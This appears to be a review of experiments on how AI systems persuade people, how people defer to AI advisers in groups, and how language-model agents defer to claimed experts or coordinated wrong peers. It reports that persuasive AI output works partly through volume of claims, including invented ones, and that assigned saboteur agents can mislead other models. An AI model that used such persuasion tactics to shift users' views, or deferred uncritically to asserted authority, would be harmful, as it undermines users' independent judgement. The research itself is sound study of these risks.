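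Nearly all of the advantage came from people who already had the right answer and held it firmly. People who were unsure were about as easy to lead to the wrong answer as to the right one. Truth therefore offers limited protection, since people often ask an assistant about things they do not know. Rating oneself as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability did not help, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

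Bare hints for true answers had no advantage over hints for false ones, so conversation seems to bring out weaknesses in a false position. Sometimes this happened because the model gave in. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size daily was half as big as on day 10. When GPT-4.5 was supposed to defend the false answer, day 5, it gave in in 54% of conversations. Excluding every conversation in which a model gave in made the overall advantage of truth slightly smaller, and it no longer quite reached statistical significance.

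### Debaters and canvassers

An AI that can out-argue other participants about canoes may not be able to out-argue an expert. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, though results varied widely between studies. The people in such comparisons were often laypeople with little reason to try hard.

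Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with more skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. Some talked to an AI and others to one of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

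The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI and a tool that showed what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 55 words and take about 90 seconds over each, as debaters do, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without these limits, its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly.

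People were talking to an AI in both conditions, so a general readiness to defer to machines cannot explain why the faster AI persuaded more. The faster AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slower one. Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted nearly all of the differences in persuasion, and predicted them better than the number of words did. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already found a link between checkable claims and persuasion in their 2025 *Science* paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*.

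A long list of claims can still work as an expertise signal. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Someone who changes her mind because of an invented statistic is responding to a reason, but she is also partly deferring to its source because she hasn't checked it.

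Assured wording is a less convincing explanation for AI's persuasiveness. Liu and colleagues linked only about 1.5 points of Claude's 8-point advantage to words such as "completely" and "totally". DeepSeek v3 used such words more often than Claude and was less persuasive. In the experiments with debaters, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for wording did not reduce its lead.

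Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers contacted people again, usually after about ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A team that decides on the day of the conversation would do so before the effect had faded.

### An assistant against a panel of experts

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, studied what happens when an AI assistant contradicts experts. They told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city that plans a flood barrier. A panel of experts had identified risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other services. Participants said whether they approved the budget and how confident they were in the experts. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. After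 this conversation, the participants decided again.

Of the 291 people who had first approved the budget, 57% now rejected it. Only 9.5% of the other 116 switched to approving it. Overall approval fell from 71% to 33%.

The experts and the assistant gave opinions about an invented project, and by design neither side was correct. The experiment therefore measures influence but cannot show whether people relied on the assistant too much. The assistant also had several advantages, because it spoke last, could answer questions while the experts could not, and ended its answers by encouraging people to reconsider the budget.

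No group heard from the experts last, so the experiment cannot rule out that people gave more weight to whichever side they heard last. There was also no group that decided twice without talking to the assistant, so people may have taken the second question as a hint that they should change their answer. That 9.5% switched towards the experts suggests that mere indecision does not explain the result. A human critic with the same arguments might have been as persuasive.

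Average confidence in the experts fell only from 67 to 60 out of 100, so many people rejected the budget while still thinking fairly well of the panel. This fits better with people responding to specific objections than with people shifting all their trust from the experts to the AI.

### Flattery and a friendly tone

Yazan and colleagues also varied the assistant's manner while keeping its arguments the same. Some people got a neutral tone, and others got greetings, emojis and praise for their questions. Separately, the assistant explained its points to some people with analogies from their own job, studies or hobbies.

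The plain, neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts most, by 11.5 points. The drop was 4.0 points with a friendly tone alone and 4.4 with personal analogies alone. With both, it was 8.2 points, which was not reliably different from the plain version. The assistant's style did not detectably affect decisions, and in every group between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget reversed their decision. The analogies added about 21 words to each answer but no new arguments, and in this case the extra length did not help.

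Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found in their transcripts that when a model flattered people in its first message, the odds that it would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high, even after allowing for how those people had opened the conversation. But the study did not assign flattery at random, and a model may flatter people who already seem receptive. GPT-5 was still highly persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Yazan and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they assigned tone at random, but they tested praise only in combination with emojis.

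Results on personalisation are mixed elsewhere too. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that GPT-4, when given personal information about people, could persuade them better than humans did. In the much larger experiment in *Science*, with about 77,000 participants, personalisation was ineffective.

### Reasons for a moral choice

Moral questions are a useful test because people tend to prefer human advice on them. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group answered alone. Another joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer, usually one that most people would find wrong. The other two groups heard the same answers from a supposed AI, one group with no justification and the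 other with a sentence or two of justification.

The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, while the AI that gave only answers had clearly less effect. But each group had only about 40 people, so the majority's true influence could have been noticeably greater than that of the AI that gave reasons. The paper's conformity score is also hard to interpret, because it measures how far people's answers were from those of people who decided alone, yet the paper counts a smaller distance as more conformity.

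The clearest difference was in how often people's public answers departed from their private ones. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote on a private form, compared with 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons. The majority's influence was therefore largely normative, as several people confirmed by telling interviewers they had feared judgement. The AI's influence was mostly informational.

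The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice and could not reply, so a brief reason can add influence even without a conversation. But its reasons cited ethical principles by name, such as the "principle of double effect", which may have made it sound knowledgeable. One participant followed an argument about why the case was ambiguous, which seems like persuasion. Another seemed to defer to the AI, saying that it had moral principles built into it and probably knew more about morality than she did. The score does not distinguish between these two kinds of influence.

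### Which designs can separate deference from persuasion

The experiments by Jones and by Venerina and colleagues compare answers given with and without an argument. This comparison shows how much an answer alone influences people, but not why adding an argument increases that influence, because an argument supplies both evidence and an impression of competence. Slowing the AI down has the same limitation, although it does rule out the label "AI" as the source of the AI's advantage.

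Varying whether the AI's conclusion is true helps separate persuasion from deference. People who were sure of a right answer resisted arguments for false conclusions more than arguments for true ones, so they were not deferring blindly. People who were unsure showed little sign of weighing the arguments. The balance between persuasion and deference therefore seems to depend on what people already know.

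A more direct test would add a condition in which the AI gives text as long, fluent and confident as a real argument but irrelevant to the question. If people followed it as often as a real argument, the appearance of reasoning would be enough to persuade them. None of these experiments included such a condition, and the personal analogies in the flood-barrier experiment are only a rough substitute.

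Researchers could also test whether people can apply what they were told to a new problem. Someone who understood why the water level falls when the rock leaves the canoe should be able to work out what happens with a block of wood instead, while someone who merely deferred would have to ask the assistant again. With wood, the level stays the same, because wood floats and so displaces its own weight of water whether it is in the canoe or in the water.

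## Experiments that put AI into a group

At work, people can often check an AI assistant's answer with a colleague, or a colleague's answer with the assistant. They also notice who agrees with whom, and can take agreement as a sign of competence. In some group experiments, researchers recorded how much an AI changed people's decisions. In others, they recorded only how the discussion went or how people felt about it, which is weak evidence of deference.

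### Equally accurate humans and AIs

In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) tested whether people give the same weight to human and AI advisers who are equally accurate. They asked 60 Americans to imagine being an assistant physician whose patient has either appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. In each of 52 cases, participants learned one symptom and up to three diagnoses, supposedly from human or AI clinicians. They then chose a disease and said how likely they were to be right.

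Participants knew that each source, including the symptom, was right 66.7% of the time and that the clinicians had independent information. A source that is right two times in three doubles the odds of the disease it points to. If both diseases are equally likely at first, two agreeing sources raise the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Three raise the probability to 89% and four to 94%. Opposing sources cancel out, so three against one gives the same probability as two in agreement. The highest probability in the experiment's cases was 89%.

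The researchers used this measure to define two kinds of influence. Influence was informational when people responded to the strength of the evidence, and normative when they gave one source more weight than an equally accurate one. People responded to the evidence, choosing the likelier disease 90% of the time when its probability was 89%. The mix of human and AI clinicians made no detectable difference to this response, though the test could rule out only a large difference.

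People gave human clinicians slightly more weight than AIs, most visibly when the evidence was evenly split. They chose the disease indicated by the symptom 69% of the time when one human supported it and two AIs supported the other disease, but 57% of the time when one AI supported it and two humans supported the other. The human advantage disappeared at 89%, where most people were already close to certain.

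To estimate the weights, the researchers fitted an adjusted version of the log-odds rule:

log-odds of appendicitis = b<sub>own</sub>E<sub>own</sub> + b<sub>human</sub>E<sub>human</sub> + b<sub>AI</sub>E<sub>AI</sub>

Each E adds up the evidence from one kind of source, with +0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for every sign of appendicitis and −0.69 for every sign of diverticulitis. The full equation also has a constant, because people slightly preferred one disease. Someone who followed the rule exactly would give each kind of source a weight of 1. Participants gave a weight of 1.41 to the symptom, 1.00 to human clinicians and 0.87 to AI clinicians.

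People's preference for human advice over AI advice has only a small practical effect. Starting from 50%, one diagnosis from a human, with a weight of 1.00, raises a person's belief to 67%, and one from an AI, with a weight of 0.87, raises it to 65%. People's preference for their own evidence over human advice was about three times as strong as their preference for human advice over AI advice.

The extra weight participants gave to humans was also probably not normative influence in Deutsch and Gerard's sense, because the clinicians were fictional and nobody could approve or disapprove of the participants' choices. Participants may instead have treated agreement among humans as stronger evidence. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have thought the human clinicians were more accurate, despite being told otherwise. Participants may also have thought of several AI clinicians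 as a single system, which would have been a good reason to give two agreeing AIs less weight than two agreeing humans.

### When accuracy varies

In a second experiment, the advisers differed in accuracy. Fifty people judged 72 cases with either three AI clinicians and one human or three humans and one AI, and a bar chart showed how accurate each source was. For example, three AIs, each 65% accurate, might diagnose diverticulitis, while a human and the symptom, each 55% accurate, pointed to appendicitis. In that case, diverticulitis is 81% likely.

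People followed the majority more often when its members were more accurate than the lone clinician (75% of the time) than when they were less accurate (about 32%). These figures were nearly the same for human and AI majorities. Human and AI advice now each had a weight of 0.30, and the symptom had a weight of 0.72.

Zhong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the human advantage disappeared, none of which they tested. Participants may have paid less attention to who was speaking because they were tracking different accuracies, or the charts may have made competence more noticeable than identity. In the first experiment, participants read about accuracy only once, so they may have forgotten it and fallen back on a preference for humans.

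People may also have used all the advice so little that a difference was hard to see. If they had still given AI advice 13% less weight, the weights would have been 0.26 for AI and 0.30 for humans, and an experiment with 50 people could easily miss that gap. When the evidence made one disease 99% likely, people chose it only 68% of the time, so many of them probably found the charts hard to use. Showing people how accurate each adviser is may therefore remove a preference for humans without improving decisions.

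### Titles and the power to punish

An adviser who can punish people gives them a reason to comply even when they think the advice is wrong. Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams* (2024), separated this power from the formal authority of a title or role. Formal authority alone did not significantly affect people's decisions, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Participants made worse decisions when an authority figure could decide whether to punish them, and human and AI authorities influenced them to a similar degree.

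The finding on titles seems to conflict with the experiment on Air Force sergeants, who thought less of their own ability when they believed their partner was a captain. But a captain's rank mattered in the sergeants' daily lives, while participants may have little reason to respect a title an experimenter has just given an adviser. The effect of a title may also have been too small to detect.

The finding on punishment suggests that an AI can exert normative influence if it controls something people care about. Most assistants don't, but a system that rates employees' work or assigns their shifts does, so employees may follow its suggestions for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

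### When several AIs agree

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people use advice from several AI systems answering the same question. The 348 Japanese-speaking participants each made 50 predictions on one of three topics: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants gave a first answer, read advice from AIs with short explanations, and answered again. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of the cases, while participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time.

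In the first study, 260 of the participants got advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants were more accurate with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

People followed a panel much more readily when it was unanimous. The table shows what they did when they disagreed with the majority of a three-AI panel.

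| Task | Majority right: switched to its answer (unanimous / one dissenter) | Majority wrong: kept their own answer (unanimous / one dissenter) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

Unanimous AI panels corrected more mistakes than divided ones, but they also led people to abandon more correct answers. In the income task, people who were right kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60% when even one AI agreed with them.

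With five AIs, a single dissenter also made people less likely to switch answers in the reoffending and dating tasks. When the panel split three to two, people switched to the majority's answer in 21% to 30% of disagreements, compared with 33% to 54% of disagreements with a single AI, and their accuracy did not significantly improve. Tsuchiya and Baba think the split confused people.

Their caution may have been sensible, though. The AIs had learned from the same pool of 500 cases, so they probably split mostly on cases that were hard for all of them, where the majority may be little better than a guess. Even if the AIs' errors were independent, a three-to-two majority would be only as reliable as one AI, because the other four votes cancel out.

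The researchers did not control which cases produced agreement, so the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways that made people more willing to switch. People reported little pressure from the AIs, with average ratings below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. In another study with 88 new participants, giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone made no detectable difference to reliance or accuracy. These panels therefore seem to have influenced people mainly through the information they provided.

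In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) varied whether and when AI agents agreed with participants. They had 127 people from Britain and the United States discuss a factual claim and a question of values with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds of group chat. Some people faced three agents who opposed them throughout. Others had one opponent and two supporters. A third group began the same way as the second, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

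On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them, and least when there was a lone dissenter. When the supporters changed sides one at a time, people's confidence rose later but ultimately rose more than with a lone dissenter. Differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of values. The researchers recorded opinions and confidence but did not record whether people ended up closer to the truth.

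Lee and Lee conclude that agreement among the agents influences people independently of what the agents argue. But three opposing agents can make more arguments than one, and in the experiments with elite debaters, the number of checkable claims correlated closely with how much people changed their minds. To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers would need to have one agent make all the arguments that three agents make in another group.

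Agreement sometimes backfired. When agents sounded repetitive or unresponsive, some people suspected a coordinated campaign and became more confident in their original view. Others dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously because it seemed independent. They were right to value independence, but the dissenter was no more independent than the others, because all three agents ran on the same model and took the sides the researchers had assigned them.

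### When an AI confirms a wrong answer

An AI can also agree with what people already think. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in two quiz tournaments with 16 AI systems and 23 experienced players in nine teams. In one part of each game, the human players agreed on an answer and then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AIs. They could keep their answer, adopt an AI's or think of a new one. Comparing the first and final answers shows how the AIs influenced each decision.

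The players' first answers were right 43% of the time, a randomly chosen AI's answers 59%, and the teams' final answers 81%. A team that always picked the better of the two AI answers would have scored slightly lower, at 78%. The teams achieved complementarity, although the question writers had made this easier by choosing questions on which people and AIs had different weaknesses.

Overall, teams missed 3.7% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one. But when one of the two AIs repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer about 60% of the time (the paper gives both 57.6% and 60.7%). When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a right answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% overall.

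Gor and colleagues attribute the first of these errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But an unbiased team could make the same error. Suppose the players are right 43% of the time, each AI is right 59% of the time, all three err independently, and two wrong answers coincide one time in ten. When the players and one AI agree against the other AI, their shared answer is right about 82% of the time and the other AI's about 11%. A team that always keeps the shared answer will usually be right, but the researchers counted only cases where the shared answer was wrong, so the team would fail in all of them.

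Keeping a shared answer is riskier when everyone is prone to the same mistake. One tournament question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the right answer was Christ. A human player could easily have made the same guess, and their agreement would then have been poor evidence that the answer was right.

One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and judged that teams relied on agreement between the AIs in 55% of their revisions and on confidence scores in 2%. The teams were right to ignore the scores, because when people and AIs disagreed, using the scores to pick an answer would have been barely better than chance. Teams also got better at choosing between two AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time early on and 88% later.

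A good explanation could influence players more than an AI's agreement with them. In one game, an AI repeated the players' answer with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second AI's explanation because it cited the text of the question, and they switched to its answer, which was right. This looks more like persuasion than deference, because the players compared the explanations with the text, which they could check themselves.

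### When the AI holds some of the facts

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave 81 student teams a hidden-profile task in which each team had to choose the best of four candidates for a pilot job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Most members' own facts made a weaker candidate look best.

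Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, based on GPT-3.5, which had access to all 40 facts. In the rest, Alex replaced one of the three people and had access only to the facts that person would have had. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team but did not say how much information it had.

Teams with the fully informed Alex chose the best candidate 68% of the time, compared with 29% for teams with the partly informed Alex and 28% for teams without an AI, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Alex clearly influenced decisions when it had all the information, and the facts it gave probably mattered as well as its recommendation. Of the 22 teams that got the fully informed Alex to list all its information, 18 chose the best candidate, compared with one of the other six. But teams that asked for the full list may have been more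 thorough to begin with.

The partly informed Alex recommended a weaker candidate because its facts were misleading on their own. Teams followed its recommendation 41% of the time, compared with 79% for the fully informed version, so they did not simply defer to it. But to identify the best candidate, they also needed to combine its facts with their own, and most failed to do this even though they discussed its facts at length. All eight teams that chose correctly with the partly informed Alex had a member who had preferred the best candidate before the discussion.

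Zercher and colleagues suggest that people trust a fact more when somebody else can confirm it. At least one person on the team already knew each fact that the fully informed Alex gave. The partly informed Alex had facts that nobody else could confirm, and teams rated this version as slightly less trustworthy (3.2 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for the fully informed version). Doubting unconfirmed facts is reasonable with a chatbot that sometimes invents things, but in this task it led people to discount the facts they were missing.

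Teams with the partly informed Alex also had one fewer person, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what Alex knew. A newer model might do more to draw out facts from the others, and an AI that only facilitated the discussion could draw them out without recommending anyone.

A team may also miss information that an AI has if people don't know to ask for it, according to *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, a commentary on training clinicians. The commentary adds that people in mixed teams tend to keep their exchanges brief and about the task. If so, the team will be slow to build an accurate transactive memory of what information the AI has.

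In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld and colleagues (2023) observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses working with an AI in a simulated clinical setting. In higher-performing teams, people who drew on the AI's knowledge also tended to develop new hypotheses and speak up about doubts. Drawing on a colleague's knowledge was associated with less of both, regardless of how well the team performed. Perhaps people are more likely to consider a question settled when a colleague answers it than when an AI does, but they may also have turned to the AI because they already had doubts. These correlations don't show whether the AI changed the teams' diagnoses.

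### Teammates people did not know were AI

People's reactions to an AI teammate could come from its behaviour or from knowing that it is an AI. To separate these, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into three-person text chats without telling them that one or both of their teammates might be AI. The AIs had ordinary names, wrote casually and made occasional mistakes. Some were supportive and encouraged agreement, while others were contrarian and questioned what people said.

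Participants spent ten minutes ranking items by their usefulness for surviving a winter crash, debating what a self-driving car should do in a dilemma, or inventing a film plot. Afterwards, they identified 31% of the AI teammates as AI but also mistook 28% of the human teammates for AI, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Any influence the AIs had was therefore unlikely to depend on participants' beliefs about machines.

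Contrarian AIs lowered psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up or make a mistake without being punished. With one contrarian AI, psychological safety ratings were about 0.7 standard deviations lower than in all-human teams, and discussion quality, as rated by two researchers, was 0.9 standard deviations lower. One supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.6 standard deviations without detectably changing psychological safety. Neither kind of AI clearly affected people's satisfaction with the teamwork.

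These results are mainly about tone. The raters scored how well members shared ideas, engaged with one another and built on what others said, so a teammate who kept objecting could lower the score without making anyone's answer worse. Yan and colleagues had everyone do the task alone before and after the discussion, which came closer to measuring influence on decisions.

In the survival task, where answers could be compared with an expert ranking, people with one human teammate and one contrarian AI improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human teams, and people with two supportive AIs improved by 0.62 more. The other two tasks showed no significant differences in improvement. The contrarian AI's manner tended to make teams feel less safe, so ratings of the atmosphere would have been a poor guide to its usefulness in the survival task. The improvement scores don't show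 whether people adopted the AI's ranking or thought harder about their own because the AI had questioned it.

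## How language models respond to expertise signals

An AI teammate also has to determine how much weight to give other team members' views. Its input includes what they have written, sometimes with their job titles, and it may change its answer in response. If it weights their views wrongly, it can repeat a colleague's mistake. Researchers have studied this by rerunning classic group experiments with language models in place of people.

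### Teams with an expert among them

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, formed teams of four models. Each model first answered alone. The team then held four rounds of discussion, and a randomly chosen member gave the team's final answer. In two of the tasks, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. The researchers made one model the expert by giving it the official reasoning about every item. They measured a team's error by counting how many places each item was from its correct position and adding up the counts.

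To compare a team with its best member, the researchers use the relative synergy gap:

relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) ÷ best member's score

When a lower score is better, as with ranking errors, the numerator becomes the team's score minus the expert's. If the expert's error is 15 and the team's is 25, the gap is 10/15, or 67%.

A team can fall short by failing to identify its expert or by failing to use an expert it has identified. To tell these apart, the researchers named the expert to some teams and told them to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging. On the moon task, the average error was 25.4 with the expert named and 25.1 without, while experts working alone had an error of about 15. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from failing to use the expert. The yacht task gave a similar result.

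Naming experts helped more in a hidden-profile task about electing a student president. When each model held private facts about a different candidate, telling the team which model knew about which candidate cut the gap from 66% to 17% (plus or minus about 18 points). Transactive memory provides this kind of directory.

The paper's headline losses, 8.1% to 37.6%, come from a separate test of stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five sets of difficult questions. The last two columns below show the gaps without and with a named expert. The researchers report the first gap, and the second can be calculated from their scores.

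| Questions | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right | Gap, not named | Gap, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard, many subjects) | 29.0% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 37.6% | 24.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 50.0% | 54.0% | 61.5% | 18.7% | 12.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.0% | 82.0% | 88.5% | 16.4% | 7.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 67.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
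| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, many subjects) | 85.0% | 89.0% | 92.5% | 8.1% | 3.8% |

The 37.6% loss comes from teams that did not know who their expert was, although the abstract links it to teams that did. Naming the expert closed at least half of the gap on three of the five sets, so on these questions identifying the expert was about as large a problem as using their expertise.

The "best member" here is also a hypothetical one who is right whenever anyone on the team is, so lucky guesses raise its score. If four members guessed at random on questions with ten options, each would score 10%, but at least one would be right 34% of the time. A team scoring 10% would then fall 71% short of the "best member", even though nobody on it had any expertise. Pappu and colleagues note that the best single model typically fell 5 to 15% short of this ceiling, so the loss against a real best member was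 smaller, and on MMLU-Pro there may have been none. The ranking tasks are better evidence that models fail to use a known expert, but that evidence comes from only two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

### Why averaging hurts experts and stops saboteurs

In one discussion of the moon task, the named expert refused to move a portable heater up the list, explaining that the crew's spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another model praised both sides and proposed eighth place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues used a separate model to classify such exchanges and found that teams that compromised more had larger gaps on the moon and student-president tasks (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), while teams that deferred to the expert more had smaller ones. The correlations on the yacht task were not significant. Compromise may also partly result from initial disagreement,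 since teams that start further apart have more to negotiate.

Averaging would explain why larger teams did worse relative to their expert. Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item 13th and everyone else ranks it 5th. If all opinions count equally, a team of two ranks it 9th, a team of four 7th and a team of eight 6th. In tests of teams of these three sizes, the gap between team and expert grew with size on every ranking task, whether or not the researchers had named the expert.

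The same arithmetic limits the harm a saboteur can do. When one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to spoil the result, teams did only slightly worse. But the researchers ran each condition just three times, and the saboteur had no special standing. It would be a harder test if the team believed the saboteur was its expert.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to that test by having a chain of models choose a medical treatment. One model had already recommended the correct plan. When the prompt identified another model as the authority, the two models after it, an auditor and a summariser, adopted the authority's wrong plan in all ten runs. Without that cue, they chose the correct plan in all ten runs. All the runs used a single scenario, so they show that complete deference can happen but not how common it is.

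Whether averaging hurts a team also depends on the task. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) tested 13 models in teams of up to 30. Mixed teams did better than their average member, but no better than their strongest one on tasks where one member's right answer is enough. On rough numerical estimates, where errors can cancel out, a team of five small models outperformed its members.

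Pappu and colleagues report that human groups, unlike the teams they studied, match an expert's performance once they know who the expert is. However, Mahmoodi's human pairs kept weighting each other's opinions almost equally even after explicit feedback, which weakens the contrast.

### Senior and junior copies of one model

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted the experiment behind expectation states theory. Two models each rated how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. They then read a description of their partner, saw both ratings and could revise their own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's. Each condition had about 500 trials.

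| Pair | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, equal status | 43% | 44% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, first senior, second junior | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo, equal status | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano senior, GPT-3.5 Turbo junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano junior, GPT-3.5 Turbo senior | 77% | 74% |

The titles clearly mattered between identical models, but they came with an explicit statement of whose judgement should take precedence. In a pilot that described only credentials and experience, the two copies differed by 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The models may therefore have been following an instruction about whom to obey, whereas the Air Force sergeants had to infer competence from rank.

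Barkett's figures do not fit well with the conclusion that capability outweighs status when models differ in capability. With equal status, the stronger model deferred to the weaker one almost as often as the reverse, and the prompts never revealed which model the partner was. The measure offers a simpler explanation. It counts all trials, including those where the two ratings already matched, and two copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do, which leaves them fewer chances to defer. GPT-3.5 Turbo also deferred about equally often whatever its title, so the "reversed" hierarchy may have failed because the label had little effect on that model.

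### Experts, friends and other models

In a mixed team, an assistant may have to choose between a human expert's answer and another AI's. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets, covering reading comprehension, reasoning and moral judgement. Each question came with a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts" and the experts' unanimous answer, which was right half the time. In other versions, the nine were described as friends or other language models.

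The models repeated wrong answers from experts on 36.5% of reading questions and wrong answers from other models on 16.0%. The rates were 39.0% and 15.5% for reasoning questions, and 63.9% and 38.7% for moral questions. Because the models got 10 to 12% of the reading questions wrong without advice, the experts' wrong answers added about 25 percentage points of error on that set, and the other models' added about 5.

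Friends had no more influence than other models, so being human did not by itself increase influence. In a second experiment, a person and a language model gave opposite answers. When this led the tested models to change their original answer, they chose the person's answer 81% to 95% of the time if the person was an expert, but 28% to 40% if the person was a friend. The experiments had no AI described as an expert, so they cannot show whether models are influenced more by human experts than by equally qualified machines.

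The researchers could measure how far advice shifted log-odds on reading questions for only one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Wrong advice attributed to nine experts shifted its log-odds by 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine models and 2.31 for nine friends. That is 0.89, 0.41 and 0.26 per source. Under the log-odds rule, those weights suit independent sources that are right 71%, 60% and 56% of the time. An accuracy of 71% is a modest assumption for a real expert, so the model's mistake was accepting an unsupported claim that nine experts had been asked.

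Models also respond to finer differences in rank. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added to exam questions one line giving the opinion of someone at one of four levels of expertise. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy was 52% when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, 19% when a board-certified physician did, and 92% when a physician endorsed the correct answer. Models designed to reason step by step were also susceptible, but the researchers read each answer from the model's probabilities without letting it reason first, so this is weak evidence about how such models behave in normal use.

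In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that a stated track record shifted the preferences of three small models more than professional status did. However, a model that reads about a track record or a job title in a prompt cannot check either one.

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) found that telling models an answer was their own, rather than another model's, raised their ratings of it by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale across 40 model versions. In a separate comparison, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the errors may have been too easy to correct for any difference to show. Advice without impressive credentials could still mislead models. On 96 navigation maps, a misleading route lowered success by 19 percentage points for Command A and 14 for GPT-4.1 mini, even though both models could see the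 whole map and the location of the rewards.

### One model facing wrong peers

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied a representative agent, a model that reads five peer models' opinions and makes the final decision for a user. The researchers told some of the peers to argue for the same wrong answer, while the others answered honestly. The table shows how often the representative was right. The stereotype questions give too little information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown".

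| Representative and task | No wrong peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, social-science exam questions | 75% | 75% | 74% | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, questions inviting racial stereotypes | 99% | 99% | 99% | 88% | 47% | 24% |
| o4-mini, the same stereotype questions | 99% | 99% | 99% | 67% | 55% | 28% |

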